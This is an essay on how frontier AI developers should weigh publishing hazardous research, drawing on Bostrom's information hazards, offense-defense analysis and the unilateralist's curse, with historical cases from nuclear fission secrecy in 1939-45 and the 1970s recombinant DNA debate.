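# Whether to publish dangerous AI research, and whom to consult first

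## What can be disclosed, to whom, and why it matters

Researchers sometimes learn or build something that others could use to do great harm. They then have to decide how much to disclose, whom to tell first, and whether to continue the work. Nuclear physicists faced this choice in 1939, and molecular biologists faced it in the 1970s. In artificial intelligence (AI), it falls mostly to frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that build the most capable models. It arises mainly from their capability research, which is work to make AI systems able to do more, as distinct from work to make them safer.

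In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) introduced the usual term for this danger. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He catalogued such hazards but did not estimate how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. He thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, since ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater. The concept therefore helps identify which piece of information carries which risk, but it does not settle whether to publish.

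### What a developer can reveal

A developer who reveals only that something is possible can still create a risk, because a capable reader may be able to work out the details alone. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard. In his example, once one country had shown that an atomic bomb works, others knew that their own attempts could succeed. Even a published idea can become more dangerous when someone prominent points to it, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. An attacker has many ways of doing harm to consider, and an expert's warning about the worst of them shortens the search.

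A developer can go further and report how well its system performs the task, with a test score or a cost per success. Rivals can learn from such figures how far behind they are, and thieves can learn what is worth stealing, but governments and possible victims also gain a reason to prepare. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom judged the effects of this kind of openness to be mixed, for much the same reasons.

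Publishing a system's algorithms or source code does more to help others build their own. Bostrom worried that once everybody has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest, and more groups reach the front at the same time. He thought openness about safety methods was plainly good, as long as it did not lead to openness about everything else. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) distinguish between safety methods in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. Describing how a company trains its models to behave well gives little away, but details of the monitoring that catches misbehaviour show an intruder what to avoid.

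Developers can also release the system itself. A trained AI model consists of a long list of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. If anyone can download the weights, the model is called open-weight. In Bostrom's terms, the released weights are a data hazard, like the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Recipients need computers to run the model, but they don't need any insight or money for training, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

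Lastly, a developer can report how fast its work is moving. The most sensitive figure is research acceleration, or how much AI is speeding up AI research, because this acceleration may lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. The figure contains no instructions a criminal could use, but a competitor could act on it. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power towards its internal research, its competitors might feel compelled to speed up theirs.

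All of these risks depend on somebody else learning something. Bostrom's catalogue also includes the development hazard, a danger that comes from progress in a field even if no enemy or rival would exploit it. For instance, the new technology may be prone to severe accidents. A developer that keeps a dangerous system secret but continues to build it reduces the other hazards without reducing this one.

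### Between full publication and silence

Fully publishing an AI model means releasing the paper, the code and the weights. A developer can hold material back in several ways. Redaction removes dangerous passages from a document before publication. In a staged release, the developer publishes increasingly capable versions of a system and watches for harm between releases, as OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. Managed access lets only approved people use a system or see a result, under conditions. Anthropic chose it for Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that the company later loosened the conditions so that its partners could warn regulators, the maintainers of open-source software and the press.

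Researchers can keep work secret from the public while giving others some way to check on it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure. At one level, researchers share weights, prompts or test records with vetted outsiders who try to replicate the work. At another, they announce immediately that they are withholding something and why, then publish it when the risk has fallen or a safeguard exists. The announcement lets outsiders know there is something to ask about, but it also alerts adversaries, who may infer that the idea is worth having.

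A developer can also tell a government before anyone else. Officials can organise defences and restrain other developers, which no company can do. But they may also use what they learn for their own purposes. A state that hears of an unrepaired software flaw can have it fixed or exploit it against an enemy. The law has begun to require companies to make some of these disclosures. According to Charnock and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

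Withholding research is less secure than it looks, because clumsy suppression draws attention to the secret. In the 1980s the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a book that Bostrom calls rather dull, and it promptly became a bestseller. Secrecy also benefits the people who keep it. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that for many insiders, access to classified information is the chief source of their power. One check on this self-interest is prepublication review, in which a body other than the researchers examines a paper for danger before it appears, though the reviewers then become insiders too.

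### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Choosing among these options requires estimating the effects of publication. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a way to do this for deliberate misuse. A single paper can help both the people who want to misuse a technology and the people who want to stop them, so the net effect depends on which group gains more.

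If attackers would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from other attackers, publishing it helps them little. Shevlane and Dafoe don't extend this argument to results that another group will soon publish, as researchers often do when they stretch it, because everyone in a field could say the same thing at once. They suggest that researchers instead consider which decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

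Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some never follow the scientific literature. Some papers contain everything an attack requires, while others are useless without a large investment in equipment and further skill. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, because the design of a detection system shows how to evade it. Publication therefore matters most to people of middling ability, who are skilled enough to apply a result but would not have found it alone. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls within it depends on what the researchers release. A deep insight benefits strong groups that had narrowly missed it, code benefits weaker groups, and model weights benefit those who cannot afford to train a model.

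A warning does little for defenders if they already knew of the danger or would soon have discovered it. Otherwise, its value depends on how many more people will now look for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. A website's owner can change its code in one place, but a defence that requires millions of people to change their habits may never be widely adopted, even if it would work.

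Shevlane and Dafoe advise applying these tests to a whole line of research, because a harmless early version may have dangerous successors. They deliberately leave the economic and scientific benefits of openness out of the framework, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing. They also leave out military instability, including how rival states might react to the news.

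### Why software flaws are a poor guide

AI researchers took many of their early ideas about disclosure from computer security. The standard practice there is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells those who can repair it before telling the public, usually with a deadline. The early warning gives the vendor time to write a patch, and the deadline discourages delay. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes a current example, in which the company uses its Claude models to find flaws in open-source software, notifies the maintainers privately, and publishes the details after they have had time to issue a fix.

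Software suits this practice well because a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely, and reaches users through automatic updates. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret permanently would do little to protect users.

Shevlane and Dafoe compare this discovery with others. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from the key to a single door. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, with some reason, because the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, building by building. Uranium enrichment in the 1960s had no remedy, since a centrifuge design helps a country make a bomb but does not help its neighbour build a better shelter. In biology, the prospect of a remedy depends on the pathogen. Vaccines against some viruses can be developed in reasonable time, while decades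 of work on others have not produced one.

Many misuses of AI resemble the master key more than the software flaw, because they exploit weaknesses that can't be patched. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice. A detector might catch the fake, but running one could mean monitoring private calls and flagging real speakers as false, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Large technology companies would often have to build the defences, but they gain less from publication because they are the defenders most likely to make the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security. They based this on reasoning and analogies,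 not measurements, and the answer will differ between a voice imitator and an AI system that finds software flaws, since those flaws can be patched.

Even software has become a harder case since 2020, because AI has sped up the discovery of flaws more than their repair. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about one in eight. Many of the others may have been reported only recently, but a flaw stays dangerous until someone patches it. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the abstract of an article by the policy specialist Melissa Hathaway, who wants governments, vendors and infrastructure operators to coordinate repairs across borders and invest in automating them.

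Keeping a flaw secret while it is being repaired has also become harder. In 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors for a flaw known as "Dirty Frag". According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, people who had found the flaw independently broke the embargo within hours. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quoted a fellow software maintainer who was tempted to give up embargoes for any flaw a researcher finds with a language model, since others can presumably find it just as easily. The Linux kernel project has largely adopted this approach. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reports new guidance to treat such findings as public from the start. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, attackers are now so likely to have the knowledge anyway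 that withholding it may delay them by only hours. That is a reason to move quickly when a patch is possible, but it doesn't help with flaws that can't be patched.

### The unilateralist's curse

Often several researchers or companies hold the same result, and any of them can release it. Suppose that five laboratories have made the same discovery, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that all five care only about the common good. Each decides separately and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all five keep quiet is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. With ten laboratories it would be about 65%.

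Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each actor estimates the value of a step with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If *p* is the chance that one actor mistakes a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* actors takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A harmful step can be taken even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the most favourable estimate decides the outcome, and the most favourable of many estimates is usually too high. Similarly, the winning bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overrated the goods.

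The 41% figure assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. Laboratories that read the same evidence and share a blind spot will tend to err together, and if their errors coincided perfectly, the chance would be 10%, the same as for one laboratory. Real cases presumably lie between the two. But it is also easy to undercount the possible publishers. In the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and printed it because they believed that secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. Bostrom and colleagues thought it too early to say whether the magazine was wrong.

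A laboratory that wants to publish while others with the same result stay quiet should treat their silence as some evidence against its own judgement. The evidence is imperfect, since a company may stay quiet only to protect a trade secret. The same problem arises when any of several companies can build a system whose failure would hurt everyone, because the most optimistic company then decides for all of them.

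The 2016 paper offers three kinds of remedy. First, the actors can pool their evidence and reasoning, although if the information is hazardous, sharing it may itself be the dangerous act. Second, each can require a higher estimate of the project's value before acting. In one version of the model, where the errors in these estimates have a standard deviation of 1, two actors do best by going ahead only on an estimate above 0.54, and four only on an estimate of about 1 or more. Third, they can defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote, whatever each of them privately believes. But if only those able to act may vote, as in a vote among frontier AI developers, the result will be biased towards going ahead, because it leaves out everyone who never acquired the means to pursue the project because they thought it was a bad idea.

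The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when a step needs everyone's agreement, because any one party can block it. If five laboratories had to agree before issuing a useful warning, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, at least one would block the warning 41% of the time. Requiring unanimity therefore reduces the risk of disclosing too much but increases the risk of disclosing too little.

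Critics reply that lone action has often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history does not clearly favour conformity, which the 2016 paper concedes. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures, and that strong deference to authority may have made unilateral action rarer than it should have been in the past. Scientists now win prizes for being first, which weakens that restraint. Their answer is plausible for a race to publish, but it is weaker for an employee with a secret, whose employer can punish disclosure, so the case for conformity is also weaker there.

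### Legitimacy, transparency and escalation

Disputes about legitimacy concern who has the right to decide. A developer that releases or builds a dangerous system imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the moral appeal of a wider vote when two of the three actors able to take a step favour it, but almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. Bostrom also wrote in 2011 that scholars are very likely to overrate the importance of their own field, which is a reason to consult outsiders. The hardest objection to public consultation is that nobody can consult the public about a secret without revealing it. Developers and governments can partly avoid this problem by consulting the public about kinds of research, and the rules for handling them, before there is a particular secret to protect. This does not help with discoveries that nobody foresaw,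 where the only choice may be whether a few executives or a few officials decide.

The case for transparency is that outsiders cannot prepare for what they do not know about. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that without reporting duties a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. Companies also use their strongest models internally, where no customer sees them. But the details that would let an outsider check a company's assurances are often the ones that a thief or a competitor wants. Charnock and colleagues would split the information, giving summaries to the public and a fuller, confidential account to regulators and trusted evaluators. This meets much of the objection, but the public would have to trust the people who read the confidential part. Those readers can also be misled, because a report is hard to verify without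 access to the models. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluation group METR access to their most capable internal models.

Escalation, the third concern, means that rivals respond to news of a capability by racing, stealing, sabotaging or attacking. Racing is the best-developed part of the argument, and there are formal models of it. Bostrom's 2017 paper gives the example of a leading developer that needs six more months to make a finished system safe. If a less careful rival is close behind, the leader can take those months only by giving up the lead, and published algorithms bring rivals closer. The further claim that news would provoke sabotage or an attack needs its own evidence. The main reply is that silence may not calm rivals, who have spies, hire one another's staff, and can assume the worst of a competitor that says nothing. Charnock and colleagues think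 the danger that greater transparency would lead to racing is minimal. Their reply is more convincing for news about goals, plans and safety methods, which can reassure a rival, than for algorithms and code, which help the rival catch up.

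## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1945

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that neutrons can split the uranium atom, a process called fission. Physicists studying fission soon had to decide whether to publish their findings. Some tried to stop publication in 1939 and failed, then tried again in 1940 and largely succeeded. By 1944 the United States was close to having a bomb, and the dispute had shifted to whether its leaders should tell the Soviet Union, or anyone else, before using one.

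### What a neutron count revealed

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases energy and a few neutrons. If enough of these neutrons split other nuclei, they start a chain reaction. Suppose each fission releases *n* neutrons on average, and a fraction *f* of them cause another fission while the rest escape or are absorbed by other atoms. Each generation of fissions is then *n* × *f* times as large as the one before, so the reaction grows only if *n* × *f* is greater than 1. If *n* is 2, more than half of the neutrons must split another nucleus, but 29% is enough if *n* is 3.5.

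In March 1939 a group at Columbia University estimated that each fission released about 2 neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. In April a group in Paris under Frédéric Joliot put the number between 3 and 4. The true figure is about 2.5, so the French estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it is.

A reader could not have built a bomb from either neutron count. A bomb needs highly concentrated uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, or plutonium, an element that nobody had yet made. In 1939 physicists pictured a bomb as tons of ordinary uranium, and many of them thought it was years away, if it was possible at all. A high neutron count was a reason to put money and staff into finding out whether it was, which made it closer to what Bostrom calls an idea hazard than to a recipe.

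### Szilard's appeal to Paris

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that he persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only among themselves, in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. His colleagues were unimpressed. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks they had some reason to be, because the scheme depended on a nuclear process that nobody had observed, and many of Szilard's guesses about it were wrong (Grace, 2014, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*).

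Fission supplied the missing process for a chain reaction. In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, sent a request for secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia. Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10% and called it remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be cautious, but that Fermi took caution to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while he took it to mean preparing for one.

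On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot, warning of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". But he made no definite request and said only that he might send a cable later. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot on other business and did not mention secrecy. No cable had come by mid-March, when Joliot's group announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

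The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and had just agreed to ask *Physical Review*, the main American journal, to hold their papers. Fermi had opposed the delay but accepted the majority's view. Once the French had published, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that the number of neutrons was still unpublished. He argued that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot would have to agree to withhold his results too, because they could read his work without him seeing theirs.

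On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a definite plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists and a Washington laboratory working on the same subject promised their support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. The French replied that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's findings. Szilard explained that those findings concerned a harmless side effect, and asked again. Joliot answered that he favoured publishing at once.

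Joliot believed in open science, and his group needed to be first if it was to raise money for nuclear power. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart suggests that they might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. On 19 April Joliot wrote to Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to do the research. He and his colleagues assumed that scientists everywhere were counting neutrons, but only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. The French had made a mistake that Shevlane and Dafoe warn against, which is to treat a result as practically public because others seem about to find it. One group's judgement then settled the matter for all the others, as in the unilateralist's curse.

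Columbia soon ended its own delay. George Pegram, the head of the physics department, decided to publish partly because Rabi had learned that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results. Szilard himself had told that physicist, under a pledge of secrecy.

After the French neutron count appeared on 22 April, George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research into nuclear energy in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, summarised Katja Grace's study of Szilard in *New report* (2015). MIRI went further than Weart, saying that the publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. This oversimplifies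 the history, because the American effort to produce a bomb began only in late 1942, and Wellerstein told Grace that its turning point was a British report of 1941.

### Censorship run by physicists

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists continued. Szilard wanted the American government to organise secrecy, but at a meeting of its uranium committee in April 1940 he got only an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves.

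Szilard had already withheld a paper of his own, in which he calculated that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work. He also used the paper to press the government to act: he would publish it unless the government both asked him not to and took some action on uranium. In March 1940 Albert Einstein warned, in a letter that an adviser forwarded to President Roosevelt, that the paper would appear unless somebody arranged to hold it back.

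Other researchers began to hold papers back. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, but Pegram persuaded him to keep it secret. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper in which he predicted that a reactor would create a new element, later named plutonium, which would also split. Then on 15 June *Physical Review* printed a letter from two physicists at Berkeley who had observed the first step towards plutonium but had not noticed the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the publication.

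By then, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who chaired a small committee under the National Academy of Sciences, had asked journal editors to send the committee any paper on fission before printing it. The members reviewed the papers by post, released the harmless ones, and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within weeks the committee's reviews covered all American fission research, without any government involvement.

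Breit needed the cooperation of editors in one country, while Szilard had needed the cooperation of every leading laboratory in several countries. The war had also changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but German troops were now overrunning France. The plan still hurt authors, especially young physicists who had not yet made a name. Szilard had proposed compensating them with extra pay from a special fund.

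Secrecy soon slowed the American work too. When British scientists reported in 1941 that the United States could build a bomb, the chairman of the American uranium committee did not share the report. A British emissary had to cross the Atlantic to find out what had happened to it. He convinced Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, who took over the work and sped it up. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes the earlier American committees as "so secret from one another that they could make little progress".

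The physicists' censorship gradually became the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Wellerstein told Grace that the people who built the institutions of secrecy expected them to be temporary. In his view, Szilard's campaign mattered mainly because it led to these institutions.

### Graphite and the German programme

The large effect that historians have most often credited to the secrecy concerns Fermi's measurement of carbon. A reactor that runs on ordinary uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found in 1940 that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as the moderator. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured a much higher absorption. The German programme turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of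 it. Weart thought that Fermi's figure, if published, might have corrected the German error and could conceivably have changed the course of the war. British, French and Soviet scientists had also neglected carbon.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024), from a team led by Patrick Park of Princeton, disputes the usual account, in which Bothe overlooked gaps between his graphite bricks and traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Park's team found that Fermi got equally discouraging results in the same month as Bothe. The journal's summary, *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program* (EPJ), attributes the American success to a source of petroleum coke in Pennsylvania with exceptionally little boron, which the Americans discovered later in 1941. German manufacturers made graphite from coal, and it contained more boron. When the Germans abandoned graphite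 in 1942, both countries were still using incorrect figures for carbon. The team considers the German decision a rational response to the materials available.

If Park's team is right, Fermi's number would have helped the Germans less than Weart supposed, because they also needed purer graphite. It might still have given them a reason to look for some. According to MIRI's summary of Grace's study, Szilard's whole campaign probably slowed the German project in expectation, but it may have made little difference because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons, something nobody in America could have known in 1940.

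### Silence as a signal

Breit's committee could hide results, but journal readers could still notice that American physicists had stopped publishing them. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, noticed that recent foreign journals no longer contained articles on nuclear subjects. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin and urged him to start a Soviet project.

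Flerov was right, but his letter was not the first warning. *Bomb geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, recounts that Soviet intelligence had reported British and American work on a fission weapon soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. In February 1941, Maslov's *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy* had already put the military case to the Soviet defence commissar, relying largely on papers published abroad. Soviet scientists had therefore learned from foreign papers before the lack of new ones alarmed them. The authorities recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work, so it is hard to tell how much his inference added.

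Western physicists drew similar conclusions about Germany. In April 1940 Szilard wrote to Joliot that Germany was reportedly preventing publication on uranium and working on it in secret, and suggested that they reconsider their own policy. In both cases the silence was informative because scientists had published freely until shortly before. A laboratory that had never published on the subject would have revealed less by not publishing.

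### Bohr's case for telling the Soviet Union

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the bomb project when he reached England. He thought that a lead in atomic weapons could not last, and that without international control everyone would be in permanent danger. In a July 1944 memorandum for the American and British governments, which he later quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), he warned that "any temporary advantage, however great," might be outweighed by a lasting threat to human security.

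He wanted the wartime allies, including the Soviet Union, to begin discussing control before any question of using the bomb arose. Early talks could build the confidence an agreement would need, and he feared the opportunity would pass. He did not expect trust to be enough by itself. In March 1945 he wrote that protection against secret preparations would require universal access to scientific discoveries and international control over every major technical enterprise, military and industrial. After the war he developed this into a proposal for an "open world", in which countries would know about one another's social conditions, technology and military preparations.

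Roosevelt and Churchill rejected early disclosure in September 1944 at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. The agreement they initialled, reproduced in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), kept the bomb under "the utmost secrecy" and ordered inquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". They recorded no other reason for their decision.

A few days later Roosevelt questioned his advisers about Bohr. Bush noted in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) that the president was very worried about security and wanted to know whether Bohr could be trusted. Bush and Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, vouched for him. But Bush understood the proposal to mean that Britain and America would together control the bomb and keep the peace after the war. Bohr had argued for an agreement that shut no nation out of the peaceful uses of atomic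 energy, so at least some of the officials who discussed his plan had misunderstood it.

Bush wanted more openness than Roosevelt did. He feared that an exclusive partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia, and was disturbed that Roosevelt had discussed post-war policy with Churchill before consulting his own secretary of war, Henry Stimson. On 30 September Bush and his colleague James Conant sent Stimson a memorandum in favour of a free international exchange of scientific information. American officials chose a monopoly instead, as Turchetti (2020) describes in *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, justified this in a memorandum to Stimson in April 1945, arguing that a continued American lead would make the country much safer and greatly improve the chances of peace. Two days later Stimson told the new president,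 Harry Truman, that the lead almost certainly could not last indefinitely (*Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson, 1945).

### The Franck Report

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, including Szilard, asked the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes, Szilard and colleagues, 1945), they said they had no special authority on international policy, but felt obliged to speak because they belonged to a small group that knew of a danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

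The scientists argued that other countries already knew the basic science, and that controlling the uranium supply would not hold them back for long. Having more bombs would not make America safe either, because a rival that feared falling behind might strike first. Only an international agreement with inspections could offer protection. An unannounced attack would make such an agreement harder to reach, since other nations would distrust a country that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly used it. The scientists recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. If Japan still refused to surrender, America might then use it with the approval of the United Nations and the American public.

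The case for a demonstration depended on a reasonable chance of agreement. If there was little chance, the scientists thought that even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would prove that the bomb worked and start the race sooner. They thought America would then do better to say nothing and extend its lead. They also saw objections to silence. Congress and the public might not pay for further work without a demonstration, and other nations might already know of the project and become more suspicious if America said nothing. The scientists left the choice to the country's political leaders and asked them not to base it on military tactics.

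A panel of four senior project scientists, among them Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war. Stimson later defended the decision to use the bomb in *Harper's Magazine*. He wrote that a bomb that failed after a warning would have undermined the effort to make Japan surrender, and that America had no bombs to waste. These arguments were about ending the war, while the Chicago scientists had mainly been concerned with what would come after it. Szilard drafted *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which 68 members of the laboratory signed on 17 July. Secrecy prevented them from appealing to the public as well. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

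### The Smyth Report

Within a week the government published an account by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, of how it had built the bomb. Officials had been considering such a disclosure for at least a year. In September 1944 Bush told Roosevelt that almost every aspect of the project should become public when the war ended or the bomb was used, and that he was preparing material for a presidential statement.

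The Smyth Report described the physics and the main methods of producing uranium-235 and plutonium, but left out the bomb's design and many manufacturing details. This redaction set a boundary for what project scientists could discuss in public. Smyth wrote in his preface that citizens could make wise decisions about the weapon only if they were informed, but the report reached them after the first decisions about its use.

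The War Department said the Smyth Report revealed nothing important, but some scientists close to the project thought it revealed a great deal. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes nine University of Pennsylvania physicists who opposed scientific secrecy and set out in autumn 1945 to work out how the bomb functioned and publish the details. The War Department objected. In September 1945, Vannevar Bush told Truman that the secret lay mainly in the construction of the bombs and the manufacturing processes, so exchanging scientific knowledge with the Soviet Union would not give it away.

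### Whether openness would have prevented an arms race

By the time Roosevelt rejected Bohr's idea, the Soviet government had known of the Western work for about three years and had put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge of its own project. Documents that Russia's foreign intelligence service released in 1992 show how much its predecessor had learned. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998) calls the amount of detail extraordinary. Telling Stalin that the project existed would therefore have given away very little, and Roosevelt's fear of a leak through Bohr was misplaced. But the news alone could not have prevented a Soviet programme, because one had already begun.

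An early approach could still have affected how far America and the Soviet Union trusted each other. But the agreement Bohr wanted would have required Stalin to admit inspectors to Soviet factories and military sites and America to give up its nuclear monopoly, and neither seems likely. Post-war negotiations at the United Nations failed, which Bohr blamed on a lack of confidence between the powers. The negotiations are an imperfect test of his proposal, however, because they began after America had used the bomb without the consultation he had asked for.

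The attack on Hiroshima seems to have accelerated the Soviet effort. Two weeks later Stalin placed the project under a special committee led by Lavrenti Beria, the head of his secret police, and gave it far greater resources. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The Chicago scientists had estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. A demonstration on an island would also have shown Stalin that the bomb worked, so it might have preserved some trust without delaying his programme.

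## Gene splicing, bird flu and AI protein design

In 1939 Szilard tried to keep physicists from publishing. The molecular biologists who worried about gene splicing in the 1970s published freely but asked one another to stop certain experiments. Stopping experiments reduces what Bostrom calls a development hazard, since a dangerous organism could escape from a laboratory whether or not anyone outside had read about it. Because the biologists kept nothing secret, the public could join the argument, and in one American city it did. Bird flu research in 2011 and AI protein design in 2025 again produced results that might help an attacker, the problem the physicists had faced. Both times, the plan was to give the full details only to people who needed them.

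### The halt of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1973 biologists in California could cut DNA with an enzyme, splice in another piece, and put the result into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied it as it multiplied. *E. coli* lives in the human gut and can swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease.

The first objection had come two years earlier. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to point out that the virus caused tumours in small animals and that the bacterium lived in people. Berg asked other colleagues, found that some shared the worry, and postponed that part of the work.

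In the same year Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, tried an early form of managed access. He was reluctant to share hybrid viruses that he thought might be hazardous with anyone who would not acknowledge the danger and agree to precautions. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and now ran a laboratory that wanted the viruses, listed the ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. Lewis sent samples the next month. NIH later adopted his idea of a signed agreement, but Fredrickson reports that a number of the researchers did not honor it.

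In June 1973, after a talk on the new splicing technique, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and to make their request public. The Academy gave the job to Berg. In July 1974 his committee published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and the second would splice in DNA from animal viruses. The committee also asked NIH to draw up guidelines and called for an international meeting early the next year. It admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

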